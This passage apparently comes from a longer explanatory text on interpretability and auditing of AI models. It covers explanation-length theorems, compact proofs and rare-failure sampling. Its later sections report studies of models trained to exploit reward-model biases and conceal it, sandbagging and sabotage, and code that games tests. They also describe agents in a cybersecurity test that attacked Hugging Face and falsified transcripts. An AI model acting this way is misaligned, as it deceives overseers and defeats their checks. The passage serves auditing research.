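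The terms in a rule set, such as "missed payment" in rule 4, also have fixed meanings, whereas the label "Texas" in an attribution graph is a researcher's guess based on examples of text. Ameisen and colleagues could check their guesses unusually well for addition, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as covering any sum ending in 5, when it covered only the addition of a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect labels to be even less reliable for features related to refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

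The circuit for quotation marks is closer to a rule set because it covers a whole task. However, its labels are also partly provisional, because only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

Above all, an attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas someone who understands rule 4 can apply it to the next applicant. Even familiar parts of a graph may not appear in the graph for the next prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. An auditor who had identified a "say 'during'" feature in one graph might therefore have to look for a different one in the next.

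## How short a faithful explanation can be

Attribution graphs leave out small influences, concept lists match a network only some of the time, and the clearest circuits come from small models built to be sparse. Better methods may close these gaps, or it may be impossible to explain a capable model both briefly and completely. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) conclude from a theorem that if a task is complex and a model does it well, no explanation of the model can be both completely faithful and interpretable by people.

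### A lower limit on length

The theorem relates two quantities, both measured in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. Suzuki and Wang use the conditional version, in which the program is also given the model's input and so doesn't need to describe it.

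Log loss measures how badly a model predicts the right output. If the model gives that output a probability of q, the loss is −log₂ q, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives a loss of 10 bits.

A completely faithful explanation, in their sense, is a text from which a fixed program can calculate the probability of every output the model might give, as precisely as anyone likes. The model's code and weights meet this standard, while a plausible summary does not. The theorem is

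log loss + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C + c,

where E is the length of the explanation in bits, C is the complexity of the right output given the input, and c is a constant that is the same for every model, input and output.

The proof uses the explanation to calculate the model's probabilities, then uses those to design a code in which likely outputs have short codewords. The codeword for the right output is about as long as the log loss. Together, the explanation and the codeword amount to a program that produces the output, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for the extra length needed to mark where the explanation ends, and the constant accounts for the fixed programs that interpret the explanation and the code.

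Suppose the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the model's loss is 2,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation and the logarithmic term must make up the other 8,000. The logarithmic term is about 26 bits, so the explanation needs at least 7,974 bits, or about 1,140 characters at seven bits each. If a better model cuts the loss to 500 bits, the minimum rises to about 1,350 characters. These minimums are for explaining the model's behaviour on a single input. An explanation of the whole model must be at least as long as the longest one needed for any input, again up to a constant.

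### Fourteen years of reading

Suzuki and Wang compare the length of a model's weights with how fast people read to show that the weights are useless as an explanation. At 238 words a minute and 4.6 characters a word, someone reading nonstop would get through about 4 billion bits of English in a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is very small for 2026, takes up 56 billion bits at eight bits per parameter, so reading it would take 14 years.

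Even that estimate is optimistic, because weights are not English prose. At two characters per weight, the small model's weights would fill 14 billion characters and take 24 years to read at the same speed. Memory is a much tighter limit. The record for reciting pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits, and the small model's weights contain about 240,000 times as many bits.

This calculation gives the length of one complete explanation, but a much shorter one may exist. The theorem gives a minimum length, which in the example above was a minute's reading. Nobody knows where the shortest complete explanation of a real language model falls between such extremes.

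### What the theorem leaves open

The minimum can be very low, because no output has a complexity much greater than its own length. A program can always contain the output and print it. If the bank's network answers only "approve" or "refuse", each right answer is one bit long, and the theorem sets almost no minimum length for an explanation. Even if the same inequality is applied to all 200,000 of the year's decisions as a single output, it can never require more than 200,000 bits, or about 26 minutes' reading. The theorem is a more serious obstacle for language models, which produce long and varied outputs.

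The constant could also cancel the minimum. In the proof, it subtracts three times the length of the program that interprets explanations, plus some other terms. If that program were only 3,000 bits long, or about 430 characters, the constant would remove more than 9,000 bits, which is more than the 8,000 in the example. A tighter proof could probably subtract the program's length only once. But a program that interprets ordinary English would be far longer than 3,000 bits, since the best ones known are language models.

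The constant matters because the interpreting program represents what a reader already knows, such as what an odd number is. If the program already contained the bank's network, the words "the bank's network" would be a complete explanation. The constant is the same for every model, so it matters less as outputs become more complex. However, Suzuki and Wang do not estimate it, so it is unclear how complex the outputs must be before it becomes negligible.

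A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, yet "heads has a probability of one half each time" completely explains the best possible model of them. This is consistent with the theorem because the model's log loss is also 10,000 bits, so the explanation doesn't have to account for any of them. Only complexity beyond the randomness in the task requires a long explanation, and Suzuki and Wang show in an appendix that this excess can be arbitrarily large. Their example is a task whose only right answer is a long string without any pattern. A model that gives this answer a probability of 1 has no loss, so its explanation has to contain the string in some form.

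Language must fall somewhere between the coin tosses and the string, but there is no way to measure where. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Suzuki and Wang see little hope of computing their own measure in practice. They instead cite the fact that computers did not write good text until large language models arrived. This argument is reasonable, but failing to find a short program is weak evidence that none exists.

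Another objection is that length is a poor substitute for interpretability. Suzuki and Wang claim only that an explanation must be short to be interpretable. They argue that a long but regular explanation could be compressed into a short program, which the theorem would also rule out. This argument works for a million repetitions of "01", but less well for a textbook, which has little repetition and which people can read a chapter at a time.

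Short explanations can also be useless. Given unlimited time, a page of code could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation. The code would be a completely faithful explanation of a perfect player, but a grandmaster would learn nothing from it. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they ignore running time.

The theorem covers only complete faithfulness, which is its most important limitation for auditing. An auditor who wants to know whether the network refuses women more often than men with the same finances does not need the exact probability of every output. Suzuki and Wang advise researchers to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. But they go too far in saying that AI governance should assume explanations are always incomplete, because the five-rule loan model is its own complete explanation, and small models often do well on tabular data.

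A slightly less faithful explanation may be much shorter. Another appendix in the same paper describes tasks whose exact rule takes arbitrarily long to state, although a model with a short explanation predicts almost as well as possible. The short version differs from the exact rule only in the probabilities of two outputs, one of which is very hard to describe. Omitting this difference barely worsens predictions on average, but an auditor would want to know about it if the hard-to-describe output were the fault.

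The theorem implies that if a task's right answers are long and sufficiently irregular, no future method will give a short, complete explanation of a model that does the task well. The auditor therefore has to decide what to leave out, and then find out how much the omission could matter.

### Proving one thing about a model

It is easier to prove that a network has a particular fault than to prove that it doesn't. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that an input that triggers the fault is itself an efficient proof, because anyone can run the network on it and see the result. To show that no such input exists, a verification program has to produce a proof that another program can check.

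Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten such proofs by using an understanding of the model. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each model had one attention head, and the researchers could describe how it worked. It gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied whatever it attended to.

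The researchers wanted to prove that the model is right on at least a certain share of inputs. The longest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs. The shortest takes no work, but it guarantees only an accuracy of at least 0%, which is useless. They devised 102 proof strategies and compared the length of each proof with the accuracy it guaranteed.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
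|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the model's overall structure | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention and copying work | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder worst case | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof saves work by checking only simple inputs. If the model is right on (10, 50, 10, 30), (20, 50, 20, 30) and a few similar inputs, its structure ensures it is also right on (10, 50, 20, 30). The third proof groups small numbers together, because the model gives them so little attention, and simplifies other parts of the calculation.

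A proof treats every unexplained part of the model as if it did the most harm possible. This is much stricter than replacing the unexplained parts with their average activity, as Gao and colleagues did to test their circuits. It can be too strict when two parts of the model depend on the same number, because a careless proof uses the worst value for each part separately, even though the number can have only one value. Reducing this mistake accounts for the difference between the last two rows.

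The strict test is useful for grading explanations. Among proofs of the same type, models that matched the simplified account of attention more closely tended to get better guarantees. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied the same test to networks that had learned operations such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation gave better guarantees from shorter proofs than earlier explanations of such networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to judge any explanation of a mechanism, since they reward both accuracy and simplicity.

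Auditors could in principle use the method for other properties, because the guarantee can cover any exactly defined score, such as the share of applicants whose result stays the same when only their sex changes. But a guarantee of 95.3% allows for up to 787,000 errors by the model on the 16.8 million inputs, when the true number is about 13,400. Such a guarantee could not rule out a fault that affects 1% of cases.

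Each proof has a general argument, which holds for any model of the same design, and a calculation that a computer runs on one particular model. People need to check only the argument, not the 34 million calculations. The length of the calculation is therefore a limit on computers, and a proof can be compact without being something a person would call an explanation.

### Small errors that multiply

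Worst-case reasoning becomes much harder in larger models. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the attention calculation separately, each error was small, but their worst-case total was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation of why the small errors don't build up would be understandable to people.

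*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) met the same problem in a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but its features describe many layers at once. The researchers worked out how to turn one into a proof automatically, because writing a proof by hand for every model and task was holding the method back. The proof limits the error layer by layer:

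error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit after ten layers is about 295, even if the real error never exceeds 0.1. The researchers got useful limits for single layers of neurons but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from interactions between features that influence the same neuron. When the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions, the largest feature at each neuron supplied 60% of the total influence, up from 30%, and the crosscoders reconstructed the model's activity almost as accurately. A stronger penalty raised the share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. The academics Halford tested lost track when too many variables interacted, and interactions also make a computer's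 proof longer or weaker. Reducing interactions could therefore help both people and computer proofs, although nobody has yet shown that people find these crosscoders easier to read.

### What a computer can find

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take a computer too long. A sufficient reason for refusing the woman who asked for £12,000 is a set of facts that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are. Her missed payment and her repayments of 38% form one, since rule 4 leads to refusal whatever the size of the loan or the age of her account. A contrastive reason is a set of facts that could change the result if they were different. Her missed payment alone is a contrastive reason.

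It is easy to find the smallest reason of either kind among four facts, but 30 facts give about a billion sets to consider. Barceló and colleagues (2020) studied when a program can avoid searching through them all. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarise the results for decision trees and neural networks. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, add results for additive models, the simplest of which are linear models. In the table, "quick" means the time needed grows manageably with the size of the problem, and "hard" means the time needed by every known method can grow unmanageably in the worst case.

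| Model | Smallest sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive reason |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model with points or smooth curves | Quick | Quick |
| Decision tree | Hard | Quick |
| Neural network | Harder still | Hard |

The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find in an additive model such as the bank's scoring system. A program can add the woman's contributions, largest first, and stop when the total reaches the cut-off of four. This takes two steps, because her missed payment and her repayments contribute two points each. For a network, even checking one candidate set may be hard, because the program has to consider every combination of values for the remaining inputs.

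These limits differ from the human ones. People can follow a decision tree easily, and the path to any answer is already a sufficient reason for it. Only finding the shortest sufficient reason is hard, and an auditor could often use a longer one. If each curve in an additive model comes from its own small neural network and the inputs can take any value in a range, both questions in the table become hard, but someone looking at the plotted curves might not notice any difference.

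Some questions that matter to auditors are hard to answer even for a points system. Suppose the bank stopped giving a point for large loans but kept the point for a new account. Missed payments and repayments would add up to 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 points. Adding one point never raises any of these totals from below four to four or more, so the age of the account would no longer affect any decision. This is easy to see with four inputs, but with hundreds of inputs and very precise weights, it can be hard to tell whether an input such as neighbourhood ever changes a decision.

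Explaining many decisions together can be easier than explaining one. *Unifying Formal Explanations* considers sets of input facts that usually determine the answer. For a single refusal, adding a fact to the set can make the refusal look less certain, as the woman's six-year-old account does, so a program cannot rely on dropping facts one at a time until the set stops working. Averaged over all decisions, adding a fact never makes the answers less certain. A program can therefore quickly find a set that would stop working if any fact were removed, even for a neural network, as long as it works from a fixed collection of records. The result depends on the quality of those records, and an average may hide a small group whom the model treats differently.

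Searching for circuits involves a similar trade-off. Hadad and colleagues describe four standards for a small circuit and illustrate them with a toy network of six parts that outputs one of its two inputs.

| Standard | Parts in the example circuit |
|---|---|
| Removing at least one of the parts breaks it | 5 |
| Removing any one part breaks it | 3 |
| Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | 2 |
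| No smaller circuit works | 1 |

Adolfi and colleagues (2025) proposed the weakest standard because a program can meet it quickly. The program starts with the whole network, which works, and an empty circuit, which does not. It tests a circuit halfway between them and keeps halving the gap until removing a single part stops the circuit from working. For a network with a million parts, that takes about 20 tests. The next standard requires a number of tests that grows with the square of the network's size, which could mean a trillion for the same network. Each test may also be slow if it has to cover a continuous range of inputs.

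The 20 tests guarantee only that one part of the circuit is necessary. All the others might be irrelevant, and a person would have to study them to find out, so a search that uses few tests can leave an auditor with more to read.

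## Searching a large model for one fault at a time

An auditor who wants to know whether a model has one particular fault can ignore most of the model. Suppose she suspects that the bank's language model recommends refusing people from a certain neighbourhood. She might proceed like this:

1. She asks whether the neighbourhood affects the recommendation.
2. She guesses that the address at the top of the letter is enough to change it.
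3. She takes 500 letters and copies each one with an address from another part of the city.
4. She runs both versions. The recommendation changes for 40 letters. When she swaps in another street in the same neighbourhood, it changes for only three.
5. She asks whether the model responds to the neighbourhood's name or to the postcode, and starts again.

At any moment the auditor has to think about her guess, perhaps one rival guess, and the latest result. That is within the roughly four chunks that Cowan estimates working memory can hold, and she can keep the rest in her notes. Working memory becomes a problem again only if the fault depends on a combination of several facts, and even then she can test the combination by counting refusals once someone thinks of it.

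A vocabulary gap can stop the auditor at the second step, before she has a guess to test. If each guess takes three days to test, she can test only 20 in 60 working days, and she may learn nothing from them about the twenty-first. The tightest limit on this kind of audit is therefore usually how much of the model's behaviour she can check.

### Looking for a hidden aim

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim, then had four human teams investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public copy of the model and describe both versions in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

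The experimenters trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents they had written describing 52 supposed biases in these scores, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

Someone talking to the model might notice film recommendations, needless decimal places, reminders to vote and country populations in brackets. As separate oddities, these four would already fill working memory, and there are dozens more. But they can all be explained by the model writing whatever it has learned that reward models score highly. An auditor who thinks of this can treat the oddities as one chunk and predict others. The public copy did exploit biases that the researchers had described in the documents but left out of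 its later training.

The aim left evidence in three places, each of which requires different access:

| Evidence | Access required | What there was to find |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Use of the model | Odd habits, and occasional disclosures when the model wrote as someone other than the assistant |
| Learned features | The model's internal activity and a sparse autoencoder | In the public copy, a feature that was active when the model exploited a bias |
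| Training data | The documents | Descriptions of the biases |

Marks and colleagues got disclosures in 1.2% of samples when the model wrote the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% when it wrote about the assistant in the third person. At those rates, an auditor would need about 250 samples of the first kind, or 25 of the second, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disclosure. Both rates fell to nearly zero in the public copy after the researchers trained it to resist questioning.

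The feature would not have been easy to interpret. In the model the researchers copied, it responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so a label based on ordinary text might never have mentioned reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether finding it would have led a team to the hidden aim. The original exercise used a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents, which probably made the relevant features easier to find. In a real audit, nobody would know which documents to include.

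### Two hours and 240 hours

The four teams investigated only a faulty model, so they could not flag a sound one by mistake. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added sound models to a similar exercise on sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. One team trained two models to sandbag and three that did not, some with distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

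Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, set an easier problem. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but not to hide it, and mixed them with two benign models. One researcher examined all five, using transcripts that an auditing agent (an AI system that investigates another model) had already produced.

| Exercise | Human time | Models classified correctly |
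|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, first phase | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Sandbagging, second phase | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Open sabotage | 2 hours | 5 of 5 |

In the first phase, the team looking for sandbagging wrongly flagged all three normal models and missed one of the sandbagging ones. In the second, the team could also train the models, but still did worse than the 2.5 correct answers expected from random guessing. The exercises differed in too many ways to isolate one cause, but concealment probably mattered more than the number of hours auditors had. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including five from a practice game, are too few to estimate how often such audits succeed.

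The sabotage audit also depended on choosing what to read. At one a minute, the researcher could have read only 120 of the about 2,100 transcripts in two hours, or under 6%. He identified only one saboteur from the agent's summaries and average scores. He caught the other two by reading transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

Averages can hide a few serious cases. If ten of the 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for sabotage and the rest scored 2, the average would be 2.04. Treutlein and colleagues suspect something similar happened, because many of the other transcripts contained milder or more erratic misbehaviour.

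### What a planted fault can show

When experimenters plant a fault in a model, they know what the auditors should find. If the auditors don't find it, we learn that they can miss a fault of that kind. Finding it shows that their method works on a fault planted that way, but faults may arise differently in ordinary training.

The way experimenters plant a fault affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of behaviour using two methods. Models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. An accidental fault may not come from training on such documents.

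Planted faults can also be unusually hard to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that training a model directly to sandbag removes the reasoning that might otherwise reveal the sandbagging. But their models did not resist attempts to restore their full performance, whereas a model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals might.

We cannot learn much about the vocabulary gap from these exercises. Somebody must be able to describe a fault to plant it deliberately, so the auditors are looking for something people already have words for. They also know that a fault is likely. Suppose an audit flags 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. If three models in five are faulty, as in the sabotage exercise, about 93% of the models it flags are faulty. If one model in 100 is faulty, that share falls to about 8%.

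Audits of models without planted faults avoid some of these problems. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, researchers describe auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release with a tool that turns internal activity into sentences. The tool revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers supported this finding with independent methods. This is better evidence that looking inside a model can reveal unplanted behaviour, but nobody has a full list of the model's faults, so nobody can calculate how many the audit missed.

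### Three million samples

An auditor without a good guess can read randomly chosen cases. If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent samples contain no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If n samples contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is about 5%.

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Samples without a failure | Reading time at one minute each |
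|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50,000 hours |

Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 of the bank's 200,000 decisions and finds nothing wrong. Up to about 200 applicants a year, or one in a thousand, could still be getting a faulty decision. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take one person 25 years. Even at that rate, a model that answers ten million questions a day would fail ten times a day.

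The bound assumes that the reader recognises every failure. If readers notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. This is a realistic worry, because people overlooked many concepts in Ramaswamy and colleagues' ticking task. The bound also applies only to cases like those in the sample. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that rare inputs can become much more common after release, especially when people search for prompts that make a model misbehave.

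A good hypothesis makes each sample more useful. If the auditor suspects a fault that affects only seasonal workers, who are 1% of applicants, she can take all 3,000 samples from them. Finding no failures would limit the fault to one in 1,000 seasonal workers, or one in 100,000 applicants overall. She would need 300,000 samples from all applicants to set the same limit. But sampling only seasonal workers would teach her nothing about the other 99% of applicants, where the fault may be if she guessed the wrong group.

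When a failure is easy to recognise, a computer can replace much of the human reading. A single machine generating one answer per second could produce three million in about 35 days, and a program could count the refusals. The 50,000 hours are needed only if a person must judge each answer, for example to decide whether a polite refusal gives an unfair reason.

### Dividing the reading

Twenty-five people could do 50,000 hours of reading in a year. Random samples are easy to divide among readers because each can judge a case without knowing what the others have read, as long as they agree on what counts as a failure.

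Evidence that only makes sense together is harder to divide among readers. Suppose two letters in a pile look suspicious only when someone compares them. If ten readers divide the pile at random, the chance that one person gets both letters is only about one in ten. Shared notes help only if the two readers who get those letters each think theirs is worth noting.

The team could instead divide the work by question, with one person reading everything for signs of bias and another for signs of deception. Each reader would see both letters, but ten questions would require ten times as much reading. A fault that none of the ten questions covers might also go unnoticed.

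### Looking inside for rare failures

Sampling shows only whether the model failed on each trial. After 3,000 successes, an auditor still cannot distinguish a model that nearly failed many times from one that never came close. The model's internal activity might reveal the difference, just as an engineer can find cracks in a bridge that has never collapsed.

Wu and Hilton tested two ways of using this extra information to estimate how often a small language model would produce a particular target token. The first, importance sampling, calculates how each input token affects the model's score for the target token and uses this to search for inputs that make the target more likely. It then corrects the estimate for having chosen those inputs.

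For example, suppose one kind of letter always causes a failure and makes up one letter in a million. The auditor draws from a different mixture, in which it makes up one in 100, and gets ten failures in 1,000 letters. Each failure counts as only 1/10,000 of an ordinary one, because the auditor has made such letters 10,000 times as common. The estimated rate is

10 × (1/10,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1 in a million.

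This takes 1,000 samples instead of millions, but the search has to find the right kind of letter.

The second method extrapolates from the model's internal activity and may work without any examples of failure. Suppose a failure requires two internal signals to be strong at once, and each is strong in ten of 1,000 letters, but never in the same letter. If the signals are independent, the failure rate should be about 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. If they can never be strong together, the true rate is zero and the estimate is wrong. In the version Wu and Hilton tested, a program splits each pattern of activity into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

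The researchers used eight kinds of input and held back four until they had finished developing the methods. To check the estimates, they ran the models on about 4.3 billion real inputs of each kind. They selected tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, then gave each method a budget of 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally better.

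This kind of test would show whether looking inside a model helps an audit. The researchers knew the true failure rates, gave the methods the same budget, and tested them on new kinds of input. However, the models had only one, two or four layers, and the "failure" was a token that a program could recognise. Auditors would need a similar comparison on large models with realistic faults, including a count of the hours people spend interpreting the internal evidence. Even the brute-force check would become impractical for failures much rarer than one in a billion.

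Later work has begun to extend the approach. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies the same range of probabilities with another method based on internal activity. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use internal activity to judge which unfinished answers are most likely to end in a failure, and devote more of their sampling to continuing those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates on safety-related tasks, including with large modern models.

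It may be possible to estimate some rates without sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates a network's average loss by following how its weights transform the whole range of inputs. This method was more efficient than sampling on wide networks with random weights, which are much simpler to analyse than trained language models. The paper also conjectures that, given a network's training history, some analysis of its mechanisms can match any method of estimation. If that is true, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. The paper calls this conjecture bold. Even if an estimate were correct, it might come from a calculation that no person could follow.

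### Reading 70,000 messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to work out what had happened. METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They agreed in advance to answer seven questions, including how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents tried to conceal their actions.

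About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at one a minute would take nearly 1,200 hours, while three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours in total. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, often many millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person would need about 34 working years to read them all.

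The first difficulty was getting the right transcripts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of the attack. To see how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI found three more in a closer search, and a larger check suggested that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

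OpenAI then supplied a broader set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for the name of the agents' main message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to a specific action and six more to a likely author. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. With one message in 100 unattributed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the unattributed share is about 4.7%, so the sample alone only just supports a figure above 95%. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, the investigators estimated that they could examine a bit over 90% of the activity.

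The investigators used AI agents to search every transcript for one type of behaviour at a time, in twelve sweeps. The agents rated the passages they found and wrote reports. The investigators read selected passages, some random ones and many of the messages. They added a sweep for tampering with transcripts after an earlier, broader search for deception missed examples of it. The new sweep led them to at least 96 cases. But the reports came to well over a thousand pages, and for three of the sweeps the investigators did not have time to read or use much of the analysis.

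METR concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing its answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which contributed to the misbehaviour. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was small and easy to spot.

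The investigators could read what the main model involved had done, but could not test their explanations by running experiments on it, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it, but could not rule this out. They also could not rule out that they had been misled by the AI system that did most of their reading, which was the same model that some of the agents under investigation ran on. Their searches could also have missed clearer examples of deception, especially if there were only a few.

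The seven questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including one that traces misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

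## Having other AI systems do the reading

METR's investigators had AI agents do most of their reading, and anyone who audits a large model will probably have to do the same. An agent can also run the audit itself by questioning the model, forming and testing a hypothesis about what is wrong with it, and writing a report. A person then reads a few pages instead of thousands of transcripts, but has to decide whether to believe the report.

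### How an auditing agent works

Suppose the auditor has an agent investigate the bank's language model. The agent is another language model, connected to software that lets it send letters to the bank's model and read the replies. It might work like this:

1. It sends 20 invented letters and writes in its log that the model refused three of the four applicants with seasonal jobs.
2. It adds "penalises seasonal workers" to its list of hypotheses.
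3. It sends pairs of letters that differ only in the applicant's job. The seasonal workers get more refusals.
4. It tries teachers who earn nothing in the summer. The model refuses them too, so the agent changes the hypothesis to "penalises irregular income".
5. When its budget runs out, it reports its best hypotheses, with the letters that support them.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2025, describes three auditing agents. One investigated the model with a hidden aim that human teams had already studied, and it succeeded in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs at 13% would have a 43% chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to recognise which report was right.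 The researchers had used this exercise to develop the agent, so the figures may be too high.

Another of the three agents wrote tests for behaviours the researchers named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models that had the behaviour from models that didn't. The third held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

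AuditBench, the collection of models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, allows a larger comparison. The behaviours include flattering the user, favouring Russia in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. Sheshadri and colleagues built an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and keeps a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow the list to ten predictions, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Human teams could not investigate the same model repeatedly in this way, because they would know the answer after the first attempt.

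Every version of the agent could chat with the model. Some could also write the first words of the model's answer (prefilling), have the model write the user's messages (user sampling), or have it continue text outside any conversation (text completion). Others had transcripts from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source auditing agent, or could adjust the model's internal activity to make it more honest.

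| Tools | Runs that found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second model writing varied prompts for text completion | 58.0% |
| The same, for user sampling | 53.2% |
| The same, for prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

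The three techniques helped only when a second model wrote 20 or 100 prompts at a time, so the improvement probably came from better coverage. Even with the best tool, all ten predictions were wrong in 42% of runs. When one was right, a person who didn't know the answer would have had to test up to ten predictions to find it. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a model without one.

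### Did learned features help?

Sheshadri and colleagues found that access to learned features through sparse autoencoders added little to plain conversation on any type of model, although it helped in individual cases. Some models argued against AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation. On one of them, the auditing agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It found it in eight of 16 when it could see a list of active features, including some about AI governance that led it to ask about policy. But it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs by prefilling with varied prompts, which required no access to the model's internals.

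Whether the tools helped also depended on how the target was trained. The five tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder of two kinds of training against confession. They lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger kind.

Sometimes a tool revealed the evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder listed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents misread it as an eagerness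 to please.

Agents also left tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, they never tried it. When they had Petri's summaries to read, they questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for this difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent finds. It resembles the apartment experiment, in which people could see the unusual number of bathrooms on the screen but did not allow for it. Agents more capable than Haiku 4.5, which was not a leading model even in 2025, may narrow the gap.

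### Asking about a model's activity in English

A list of features leaves the agent to work out what they mean together. Researchers can instead train a language model to answer questions about another model's activity. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did this with a copy of the model under investigation. They record the original model's activity v on some text and add it to the copy's own activity h at a few filler tokens in its prompt, which gives

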